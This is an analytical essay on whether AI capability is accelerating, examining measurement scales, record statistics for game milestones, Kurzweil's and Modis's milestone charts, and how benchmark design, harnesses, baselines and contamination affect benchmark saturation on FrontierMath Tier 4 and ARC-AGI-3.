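Felten's own calculation about self-improving machines, published by Princeton CITP, has the same weakness. In it, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after a time *T* it has grown roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. If intelligence were measured on a scale that is the exponential of this one, the same machines would improve roughly as *T*^*T*, which eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential.

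A change of scale can even produce infinite growth. According to Thorstad, the most common model of an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, this takes 18 months. Suppose that perfect chess is rated 3600 and that a program gains 50 points a year. If its skill is measured by 1/(3600 − *R*), where *R* is its rating, that number doubles in the four years from 3200 to 3400, again in the two years to 3500, and again in the single year to 3550. It becomes infinite when the program reaches perfect play, even though the rating has risen at a constant rate. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore has to specify what the machines would be able to do, as well as the shape of the curve.

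### Findings that hold on any smooth scale

Some comparisons do not depend on the scale, such as the ratio of two programs' speeds as they pass through the same level. Rescaling with a smooth function *f*, which turns each value *x* into *f*(*x*), multiplies the speed at which the value rises by *f*′(*x*), the slope of *f* at *x*. This factor depends only on the level, so it is the same for both programs.

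Suppose one family of chess programs took eight years to go from a rating of 2000 to 2400, and a later family took four. The earlier family gained 50 points a year and the later one gained 100. In ExpElo, both went from 100,000 to 1,000,000, so the earlier family gained 112,500 a year and the later one gained 225,000. The later family improved twice as fast on both scales, and would on any other.

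This comparison only works if both families cross the same Elo range. If the later family had instead gone from 2400 to 2600 in four years, both would have gained 50 Elo points a year, but the later one would have been almost five times as fast in ExpElo. A single record series passes through each level only once, so it can't provide this kind of evidence by itself.

Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the same forum, notes that taking ratios can cancel out arbitrary units, but warns that the comparison loses its meaning when every system is close to the maximum score. A family of programs may catch up there only because the others' scores can't rise much further.

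A sharp break in a trend also shows up on any smooth scale. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year until it reaches 2400 at the start of 2020, and 100 points a year from then on. Its ExpElo at that moment is 1,000,000. ExpElo is rising by about 288,000 a year just before the break and about 576,000 a year just after it, so the speed doubles on the same date on both scales. Gradual acceleration, by contrast, can appear on one scale and not on another, because a smooth change of scale can turn a smooth curve into a straight line.

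Real data are noisy, and with only a few results on each side of a possible break, an abrupt change in slope is hard to tell from a fast but gradual one. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research institute Epoch AI looked for breaks in four measures of AI capability and found acceleration in three. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so Epoch could easily have missed a break.

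A break in a trend can also come from the scale itself. Vaintrob gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult maths problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means that a model has solved 60 more problems. It might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems all required. In the second case, the jump comes from the choice of problems, and ability may have risen smoothly. A break is therefore much better evidence of acceleration when it appears in several tests built in different ways.

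### Candidates for natural units

Here, a unit is natural if people have a reason to care equally about equal amounts of it. Vaintrob counts Elo ratings among the crisp measures because the scoring is part of the activity. She also suggests more direct measures, such as how much faster people finish a task with AI, or how much profit an AI system makes.

Winning odds have a clear meaning and a true zero, and they suit games well, but they depend on the contest's format as well as the players. If one player beats another 60% of the time, with no draws, the Elo gap between them is 70 points. If the same players play best-of-three matches instead, the stronger player wins 65% of the matches and the gap becomes 106 points. Longer matches reduce the influence of luck, so the same difference in skill gives the stronger player better odds.

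Scoring best-of-three matches instead of single games mostly stretches the Elo scale, so a straight line stays roughly straight, but the odds of winning grow at a different rate. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year in single games improves its odds by 33% a year in those games and by about 54% in best-of-three matches. Measuring progress by winning odds also requires players to have a consistent order of strength, which fails when an amateur beats an adversarial program that beats a superhuman Go program.

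Felten's preferred example, the error rate, also applies outside games. It has a true zero, and halving it has an obvious meaning. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and later from 99% to 99.5%, the first gain is ten times as large in percentage points, but both halve the error rate. Which comparison matters depends on the task. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it almost never fails, with a program that looks for scientific breakthroughs, which could be extremely valuable even if it rarely succeeds.

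Error rates also cannot fall below zero. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept removing a third of a degree, nine more would bring the error to zero. The straight line that Thompson and colleagues found must eventually flatten, so a slowdown near zero would not show that forecasters had become less inventive.

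Money comes closest to measuring what people want from a technology, and it allows comparisons between very different tasks. Measuring in money can also change the apparent rate of progress, as it does in oil exploration. The success rate of drilling in the United States rose from 10% in the 1940s to 70% in the 2010s. If each well costs $5 million, near the lower end of the range that Thompson and colleagues give for onshore wells, going from 10% to 20% cuts the average cost of finding a productive well from $50 million to $25 million. Going from 60% to 70% cuts it only from $8.3 million to $7.1 million. A steady rise in the success rate would therefore bring smaller and smaller savings.

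Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. But prices and profits also respond to competition, subsidies and how quickly people adopt a new tool. In a market where the best product wins most of the customers, a slightly better model could earn many times as much as its rival. Rapidly growing revenue is therefore good evidence that AI is becoming more valuable to paying customers, but much weaker evidence that its abilities are growing at the same rate.

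## What a short list of milestones can establish

Even if everyone agreed to measure the games record in orders of magnitude per year, three milestones would give only two growth rates, which can easily differ by chance. Statisticians have worked out what chance alone does to records, mostly in sport and weather. Their results show how much a short list can prove about premises 3 and 4.

### Records without progress

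A record cannot fall, so a record series can rise even when nothing is improving. Imagine that ten research teams each tackle a game, one after another, and that the complexity each team masters is random, with the same odds for every team. The first team sets a record automatically. The second beats it half the time, and the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both. In general, the *n*th attempt sets a record with probability 1/*n*, because each of the *n* results is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number of records in ten attempts is therefore

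1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9.

The famous list of checkers, chess and Go contains three.

Krug's *Records in a changing world* explains that this result holds for any distribution, as long as the distribution stays the same and the attempts are independent. Records become rarer as attempts accumulate. A hundred attempts produce 5.2 records on average, and a thousand produce only 7.5. Records that kept arriving at a steady pace over a long period would be evidence that something had changed.

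The same mathematics can test whether complexity was related to the order in which programs mastered the eight games compared earlier. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) points out that the number of records in a random order follows the same distribution as the number of cycles in a random permutation. That distribution is well studied, so the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. By number of positions, four of the eight games set a record, and a random order would produce at least four 23% of the time. By game-tree complexity, three games set a record, and a random order would produce at least three 55% of the time. Checkers, chess and Go alone would come in rising order of complexity by chance one time in six.

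AI clearly improved over these decades, since the ratings of chess and Go programs rose greatly. That evidence comes from progress within each game, and the record series adds very little to it.

### More attempts, more records

The number of attempts has not stayed the same either. If *N*_k teams try in year *k*, the chance that year *n* brings a new record is

*P*_n = *N*_n / (*N*_1 + *N*_2 + … + *N*_n),

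which is that year's share of all attempts so far. Suppose one team tries in the first year and the number of teams doubles every year. The chance of a record then settles at one half per year, and ten years bring 5.8 record-breaking years on average instead of 2.9. If the number of teams triples every year, the chance settles at two-thirds. Records therefore arrive more often when effort grows faster, even though no team is any better than the teams before it.

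Extra attempts can also make the record accelerate. Suppose extreme results are fairly common, so that a result twice as high is only a quarter as likely. Quadrupling the number of attempts then doubles the typical record. If attempts quadruple every year, the typical record doubles every year, so each year's absolute gain is larger than the last.

Researchers first used this model to study the Olympic Games, where new records are much more frequent than an unchanging distribution would produce. According to Krug, a statistician named Yang estimated that the population of potential athletes grew by about 8% between one Games and the next. That growth would give each event only about a 7% chance of a new record per Games, too low to explain the results. Ballerini and Resnick assumed instead that the average performance improved steadily. Their model also leads to a constant rate of new records,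 so we can't tell from the rate alone whether the number of athletes is growing or the athletes are getting better.

Even in sport, improvement is harder to prove than it seems from the records. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) describes a study by Gembris and colleagues that compared athletic records with simulated results from athletes of constant ability. The real records improved faster than the simulated ones in only some events. Large jumps in long-distance running and throwing probably came from sudden causes, such as the introduction or prohibition of certain drugs. A new method can cause a similar jump in a series of games, as it did in Go.

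In *On the Records*, Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) compared 171 record series from sport, games, biology and technology. They wrote the paper in 72 hours as an experiment, so their results are exploratory, but they usefully distinguish records that arrive more often from records that improve by larger amounts. For example, records for gene sequencing cost and supercomputer speed arrived at a regular pace but improved exponentially, by larger and larger amounts.

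About two-thirds of the series were compatible with the growing-population model. But the population growth needed to fit them was at most 0.8%, so Berdahl and colleagues concluded that other causes also contributed. This counts against explaining every record by extra attempts, though the argument is weaker for AI, where effort has grown much faster. Berdahl and colleagues also left out any series with fewer than ten new records, a rule that would exclude every list of games examined so far.

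### A steady frontier and uneven games

Each game has a fixed complexity and the gaps between games are uneven, so researchers cannot measure AI at whatever complexity they like. Suppose the highest complexity that AI can master is 10^21 in 1994, just enough for checkers, and rises by five orders of magnitude every year. It would then reach chess, at 10^46, in 1999 and Go, at 10^172, in 2024.

Nothing has accelerated, and the second leap, from chess to Go, is five times as large as the first only because Go happens to be so much larger than chess. Adding shogi and gomoku would split that leap into steps of 25, 34 and 67 orders of magnitude, which still look like acceleration if one ignores the dates.

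Dividing each step by the time it took removes the illusion in this example, since both rates are five orders of magnitude a year. But this works only if a program is ready as soon as the frontier reaches its game. If the chess team is two years late and wins in 2001, the rates become 3.6 and 5.5, an apparent acceleration of about 50%.

When programs master a game, the frontier has reached at least that game's complexity. A serious failed attempt shows that the frontier is still lower, so failures help to locate it in the years between successes. If programs master chess (10^46) in 1999 and nothing else until Go (10^172) in 2024, the frontier could be anywhere between those values for 25 years. A serious failure at shogi (10^71) in 2003 would show that the frontier was still below that level, which would rule out a sudden surge right after chess.

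Programs' failures are a problem for premise 3. Shogi programs were still weaker than the best humans in 2007, which puts the frontier below 10^71 that year, but Allis's program had already solved gomoku in 1992, which puts it at 10^105 or higher. No single rising frontier can fit both results. Backgammon causes a similar problem for game-tree complexity because it has a larger game tree than chess. Defenders of the premise could limit the frontier to games that programs play by similar methods, but Go would then belong to a different series from checkers and chess.

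A failure is informative only if somebody made a serious attempt, and shogi may have received less effort than chess. Most record series leave out failures, and Berdahl and colleagues show that this can hide changes in performance. The course record for the New York City Marathon fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% over the next forty. The results of the top hundred finishers changed much more, with the range of their times narrowing sharply in the early 1980s and then widening again. Similarly, the ratings of game programs that never beat a champion are a better guide to the pace of progress than the dates when a few programs did.

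### How many milestones are enough

A quadratic curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any three milestones with different dates. When it is fitted to the usual dates for checkers, chess and Go, with complexity measured by number of positions, the curve bends downwards. It peaks at about 10^258 positions in 2049 and then falls, which a record cannot do. The perfect fit is not evidence for the curve, because testing it would require a fourth milestone.

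A simple test for acceleration doesn't require fitting a curve. Suppose the growth rates have no trend, differ only by chance, and are equally likely to occur in any order. There are *k*! = *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1 ways to order *k* different rates, and only one of them has each rate higher than the one before. The probability that the rates rise at every step by chance is therefore 1/*k*!.

| Record milestones | Growth rates | Chance that the rates rise in strict order |
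|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 5 | 0.8% |

Researchers often require a result to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. By that standard, evidence of acceleration requires at least four growth rates, each higher than the last, and so at least five record milestones. The famous list has three, and the list of all eight games has only four that set a record by number of positions. The three growth rates between those four are each lower than the last, but this would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

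The test's weak point is its assumption that every order is equally likely, because neighbouring rates share a milestone. If the date for chess moves later, the rate before it falls and the rate after it rises. Errors in the dates therefore tend to make high and low rates alternate, so a strict rise is rarer than the table suggests. With three rates, evenly spaced games and small, normally distributed errors in the dates, the chance of a strict rise is about 13% rather than 17%.

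When the intervals between milestones are uneven, the possible orders of the growth rates are not equally likely. Errors in the dates affect the rates most over short intervals, so those intervals are more likely to produce the highest and lowest rates. This can make a strict rise more or less common, depending on where the short intervals fall.

The test also assumes that someone chose the games and dates before looking at the result. A person who tried ten independent lists, each with four growth rates, would have a 35% chance of finding at least one whose rates rose in strict order by chance. Real lists overlap, so the figure would differ, but small changes to the games or dates can easily reverse the trend, as the earlier comparison showed.

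Failing the test does not show that growth was steady. Acceleration could easily produce one rate out of order, especially if a project was late. With so few milestones, even a substantial acceleration might go undetected.

### Who chose the games, and who paid

People put checkers, chess and Go on the famous list after programs had won. A list of successes leaves out the games where programs took longer or where nobody tried very hard. In 1994, Allis predicted that humans would stay ahead in both bridge and Go, but only Go is on the list.

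Prestige also affects the order and timing of the wins. Beating a famous champion brings more attention than winning at an obscure game of similar complexity, so money and talent go to a few well-known games. A company has good reason to wait until a win looks possible before paying for a large team. The date of a milestone therefore depends partly on when someone decided to make a serious attempt.

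AlphaGo is the best case for studying these effects because Go programs already had a record of progress. Just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Brundage asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how far its win over Fan Hui had departed from the earlier trend. He argued that any comparison should first account for hardware, data and effort.

The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs). Brundage could not find another Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The only other one he knew to use GPUs was Facebook's darkfmcts3, whose largest version had 64 GPUs and 8 CPUs. A version of AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and one GPU was only slightly stronger than the leading earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen.

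In DeepMind's tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000. An 800-point difference corresponds to odds of 100 to 1, roughly the gap between an amateur and a professional. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in a single leap. The size of the leap would then have depended on when the project began.

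AlphaGo also had a larger team, about 15 to 20 people compared with one or two for Facebook's program. It learned partly from a large collection of games played on KGS, an online Go server. This data advantage looks less important in hindsight, because AlphaZero later reached a superhuman level from the rules alone.

Other Go programs were also improving quickly. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur grades within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. Both used neural networks. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years, one year too early. The trend slowed after his forecast and picked up again shortly before AlphaGo's win. It is hard to tell how unusual this burst was, because programs rarely entered human tournaments before they played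 on KGS, so data from that period are poor.

Brundage concluded that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but that it was unclear whether it was still ahead after accounting for hardware, data and effort. He could not settle the question because nobody had run AlphaGo and its rivals on the same hardware. He still projected that more computing time might be enough to bring AlphaGo to Lee's level, and he gave it a very good chance of winning. DeepMind also improved the program before the match, so its win does not show that more computing time alone would have been enough.

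Spending on AI also rose outside Go. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used 300,000 times as much computing power as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* calculated that the computing power used in the largest experiments grew about tenfold a year, while the cost of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. If both figures are right, spending on the largest experiments grew between 5.6-fold and 8.3-fold a year. A faster rise in the record during those years could have come from higher spending alone, without any increase in progress per dollar.

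### The dispute over Kurzweil's milestone charts

Similar arguments about milestones began well before AlphaGo. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used charts of milestones in biological and technological evolution to argue that change was accelerating. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) explains that these charts plot the time between notable events against how long ago they happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present.

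In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out that if the line continued, the singularity should be about to happen, but Kurzweil expected it in about forty years. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on this kind of chart. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he wrote that the charts' only point was that major changes had come faster and faster.

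Kurzweil was right about extending the line, because a logarithmic axis has no zero and the present therefore lies infinitely far along it. If the gap between events is always proportional to the time before the present, the gaps shrink to nothing at whatever date the chart treats as the present. In a similar chart drawn in 1900, they would have shrunk to nothing in 1900. But Kurzweil's reply doesn't settle whether the acceleration up to the present was real.

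The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows how list makers' habits could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a historian covering a very long period picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, whatever happened in history. The post argues that list makers do something like this because they know and care more about recent events. Someone in 1600 might have listed as many great events from the previous century as people now list for the twentieth, but a modern list might reduce them all to "the Reformation".

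In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber listed breakthroughs in computing that seemed to come twice as fast each time, but he suspected that the pattern might be only a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events. About two centuries separated the first mechanical calculator in 1623 from Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer. Another century passed before the theory and first working computers of the 1930s and early 1940s, and half a century more before the World Wide Web in 1990. Extending the pattern gave another radical change by 2015 and an endless series of revolutions converging between 2030 and 2040.

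The physicist Theodore Modis, whose milestone data Kurzweil had used, drew the opposite conclusion from them. He also complained that Kurzweil's fifteen supposedly independent lists included his own, which was an average of thirteen others. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, used 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all were equally important, and defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added by a milestone is then

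Δ*C* = *I* / Δ*T*,

where *I* is the same for every milestone and Δ*T* is the time to the next. If the next milestone comes after 50 years instead of 100, the first one counts as having added twice as much complexity.

Modis fitted two curves to these values. On an exponential curve, each milestone adds more complexity than the last. On a logistic curve, total complexity follows an S-shape, so the amount each milestone adds rises to a peak and then declines. The two curves fitted about equally well except at the most recent point, which the exponential curve overestimated. The exponential curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve predicted the next ones in 2033 and 2078. Modis saw no milestones of comparable importance in the years after the internet, and took this as support for the logistic curve.

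*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) then counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone. This was ten years earlier than the logistic curve had predicted and 14 years later than the exponential curve had. One milestone instead of five is still evidence against the exponential forecast. But Modis himself decided which event counted and when it happened, so this is hardly an independent test. He kept the logistic curve in the new analysis, which puts the peak of complexity at about the present and the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

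Both analyses use the spacing of milestones to measure complexity, so neither is independent evidence that the world's complexity has changed. They also depend on very few data points. Modis notes that his data follow an almost purely exponential trend until the Renaissance, and that the six most recent milestones heavily influence his forecasts.

Modis suggested in 2012 that fading memories of the past could explain the exponential pattern. He now replies that the greatest events are unlikely to be forgotten, especially in the few centuries since the Renaissance. This is a good answer to the claim that historians have missed something as important as the printing press, but a less convincing one to concerns about how they group events. Modis combined 128 suggested milestones into 14 clusters by sorting them into time bins that grow longer towards the past. Longer bins merge events that are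 further apart, which tends to produce the widening gaps that the analysis is supposed to explain.

Popular lists of game milestones tend to leave out early entries. Othello, backgammon and gomoku appear much less often than chess and Go, and omitting them changes the trend. Forgetting early events is still less of a problem than in lists that cover billions of years, because game milestones span only decades and have exact match dates.

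### What defenders can reply

Chess and Go were famous challenges for AI long before programs mastered them, which gives defenders of the milestone argument a good answer to the charge that people chose the games after the event. In 1997, for example, Hut predicted how long programs would take to master Go. A list of games named in advance would be much less open to selection bias, although it would still have to include the challenges that programs had failed.

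Those who see acceleration in the milestones can argue that gains from more money and hardware should count, since someone who wants to know what AI can do has no reason to subtract them. If greater spending made the best systems improve faster, their capability did accelerate. This is correct, but it matters for forecasts based on the milestones, because an acceleration that depends on spending growing several-fold every year can last only as long as investors are able and willing to pay for it.

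The best reply that proponents of acceleration have to the statistical objection is that the games don't have to prove acceleration alone, because several weak signs together can make a strong case. The famous list gives two growth rates. If growth has no trend, the second rate is higher than the first half the time, so even if acceleration guaranteed a higher second rate, seeing one would only double the odds in favour of acceleration. Someone who thought acceleration 50% likely should then think it no more than 67% likely. With the usual dates for checkers, chess and Go, the second rate is lower, so the list doesn't provide this support. Four rates in rising order could multiply the odds by as much as 24, which would take the same person from 50% to 96%.

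## Whether benchmarks reaching human level sooner show acceleration

Another version of the milestone argument is based on time instead of complexity. The claim is that if AI takes less and less time to reach human level on each new task, it must be improving faster and faster. There is far more data for this version than for the list of games, because researchers have published thousands of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

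### From beginner to champion

In 2020, AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to cross the range of human performance on several tasks.

| Task | Human range | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Beginner to best player | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | Beginner to best player | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained to trained person | About 2012 | About 2015 | 3 years |
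| Go | Beginner to best player | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |

The times AI took to cross the human performance range show no steady trend. AI finished crossing it in image recognition and Go about two years apart, but the crossing took three years in image recognition and more than thirty in Go. The human range is probably much narrower in image recognition than in Go. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs had needed over 14 years just to reach the level of an untrained person. A narrow range doesn't guarantee a quick crossing, however. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that automated systems for diagnosing this eye disease started just below expert level and still took about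 ten years to reach it.

The starting dates are uncertain. For chess, AI Impacts relied on a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which rates a 1957 program at about 800 without giving a source. For checkers, Grace (2020) gives only a rough estimate that the crossing took more than 33 years and probably about 38. The first Go program dates from 1968, and AI Impacts concluded from informed guesses that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The crossing in Go could therefore have taken up to 49 years, the same as in chess.

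AI could not have taken that long to cross the human range in StarCraft, because the game came out in 1998. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures from that release, so any crossing that was complete by 2020 took at most 22 years. The end point is also lower than in chess or Go, because the professional AlphaStar beat in 2018 apparently ranked 13th in that year's championship standings.

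Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already argued in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015) that AI usually crosses the human range slowly. She found few clear cases that took years instead of decades, and the most obvious were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. She allowed that general AI might be different. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points each time computing power doubled, while her very rough calculation for human brains gave 300 points for each doubling in size. Chess programs went from 800 to 2902, which would take 35 to 70 doublings at their rate but only seven at 300 points each.

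### The Dynabench chart

The best-known evidence that AI is reaching human level sooner is a chart in Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues' *Dynabench* (2021). *Dynabench* said that machine learning models used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance on benchmarks, but now routinely took only a few years. For example, the creators of GLUE, a set of language tasks, thought in 2018 that the methods of the time could not solve it. Within a year it had saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. *Dynatask* (2022) also described benchmarks as saturating "with increasing speed".

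Each line on the chart starts at −1, the first score on the benchmark, and reaches 0 at the human score. If the first model scored 40% and humans score 90%, a score of 65% appears halfway up, at −0.5. If the first model had scored 85%, the same climb from −1 to 0 would cover only five percentage points.

The date of a chart also matters if the chart includes only benchmarks on which models have reached human level. A 2018 benchmark can appear on a 2021 chart only if models reached human level within three years. Suppose models take two years to reach human level on half of all benchmarks and twenty years on the other half, whenever the benchmarks were published. On the 2021 chart, the average would be 11 years for benchmarks from before 2001 and two years for those from 2002 onwards, even though progress had not sped up.

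Kiela and colleagues warned that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples, and they did not take the chart as proof of human-like ability. Reaching the human score on two tests of whether one statement follows from another was a much smaller achievement than matching human understanding. Models that scored over 90% on those tests could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of a similar test, for which people had written examples designed to fool such models.

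### Two recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks have lasted only months. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of unpublished, research-level maths problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

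ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. At its launch in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, which the ARC Prize Foundation later revised to 0.50%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. A news search in October 2026 found no higher score under the same conditions.

The conditions changed during both climbs, so the table keeps them apart.

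| Benchmark and conditions | Scores |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | About 5% at launch, GPT-5 Pro 13%, Gemini 3 Pro 19%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected problems | GPT-5.5 about 75%, Claude Fable 5 88%, GPT-6 Astra 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2%, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's settings | GPT-5.6 Sol 38.3%, GPT-6 Astra 99.9% |

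Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43 of the original 50. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported a record of 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which would then be half the highest possible score. The corrections may therefore explain part of the rise to the 75% and 88% in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. But they cannot explain most of the rise from 5%, because a model that solved 5% of the original problems was far below even that lower maximum.

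For ARC-AGI-3, the main change was in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the alternative preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the alternative. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% gives a gain of 92 percentage points, 37 of which came from the change of harness.

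The effect on GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's score of 7.8% with the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained, which is nearly five times as high. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold increase, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

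### How the design of a benchmark affects its lifetime

Test designers often use an item response model to relate ability to results. In its simplest form for a whole benchmark,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number *a* is the discrimination, which determines how steeply the score rises as ability rises. Rearranging the formula gives the ability that a model needs for any score:

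ability = difficulty + (1/*a*) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

For a score of 5%, the logarithm is −2.94, and for 95% it is +2.94. Ability therefore has to rise by 5.9/*a* to take the score from 5% to 95%. If ability grows at a constant rate *r*, the benchmark's lifetime is

*T* = 5.9 / (*a* × *r*).

Suppose ability rises by one unit a year. A benchmark with a discrimination of 1 lasts 5.9 years, one with a discrimination of 2 lasts 2.9 years, and one with a discrimination of 4 lasts 1.5 years. If researchers published the three in that order, a chart of their scores would look like rapid acceleration, even though ability had risen steadily.

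Benchmarks can easily differ this much in discrimination. If a benchmark mixes easy, moderate and very hard problems, the score rises slowly as models improve. If all its problems are about equally hard and need similar skills, a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

The scoring rule can also make the curve steeper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is calculated by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. If a model were equally efficient on every level, going from 0.50% to 62.7% would mean going from 14 times as many actions as the human to 1.3 times as many, so an 11-fold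 gain in efficiency would raise the score 125-fold. Actual results are less even because levels a model fails to complete count as zero.

The lifetime of one benchmark gives only the product of *a* and *r*, so it cannot show whether ability rose quickly or the benchmark had high discrimination. Testing the same models on two benchmarks can separate the two. If the same improvement triples the odds of a correct answer on one benchmark and multiplies them by nine on the other, the second has twice the discrimination. It would then last half as long at the same rate of ability growth, so its shorter lifetime would not be evidence of acceleration.

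### Launch scores and human baselines

The formula for *T* assumes that the first model scores 5%. With *a* and *r* both equal to 1, reaching 95% takes 8.2 years from a launch score of 0.5%, 5.9 years from 5%, and 2.9 years from 50%. Designers who underestimate current models will therefore produce benchmarks with high launch scores and short lives. High launch scores cannot explain the recent cases, since FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 both started very low and still rose within months. These two benchmarks are better evidence of fast progress than one on which the first model was already close to the human score.

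The human baseline can matter even more. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an early OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of school maths problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. But OpenAI's researchers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. In the item response model, going from 55% to 95% takes 13 times as much growth in ability as going from 55% to 60%. The same benchmark could therefore show AI reaching human level almost at once or only after years of progress, depending on the baseline.

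Baselines for ARC-AGI-3 differ too. The official score compares a model with the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is easier to beat, and neither baseline includes practised players.

### Training, leaks and faulty tasks

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train models on similar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became known. The model scored 30.2% on that benchmark, almost four times the previous record. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar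 games, though his benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used.

Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, noted another sudden jump on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, up from the previous record of 1.5%. Such jumps could come from better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both. A different kind of unfamiliar task would be a better test of this than new games from the same designers, because training on the genre would also help with the new games.

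Access to the problems is a more direct threat. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for testing, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. It therefore solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the others. These results give no sign that access helped, but eight problems are too few to rule it out.

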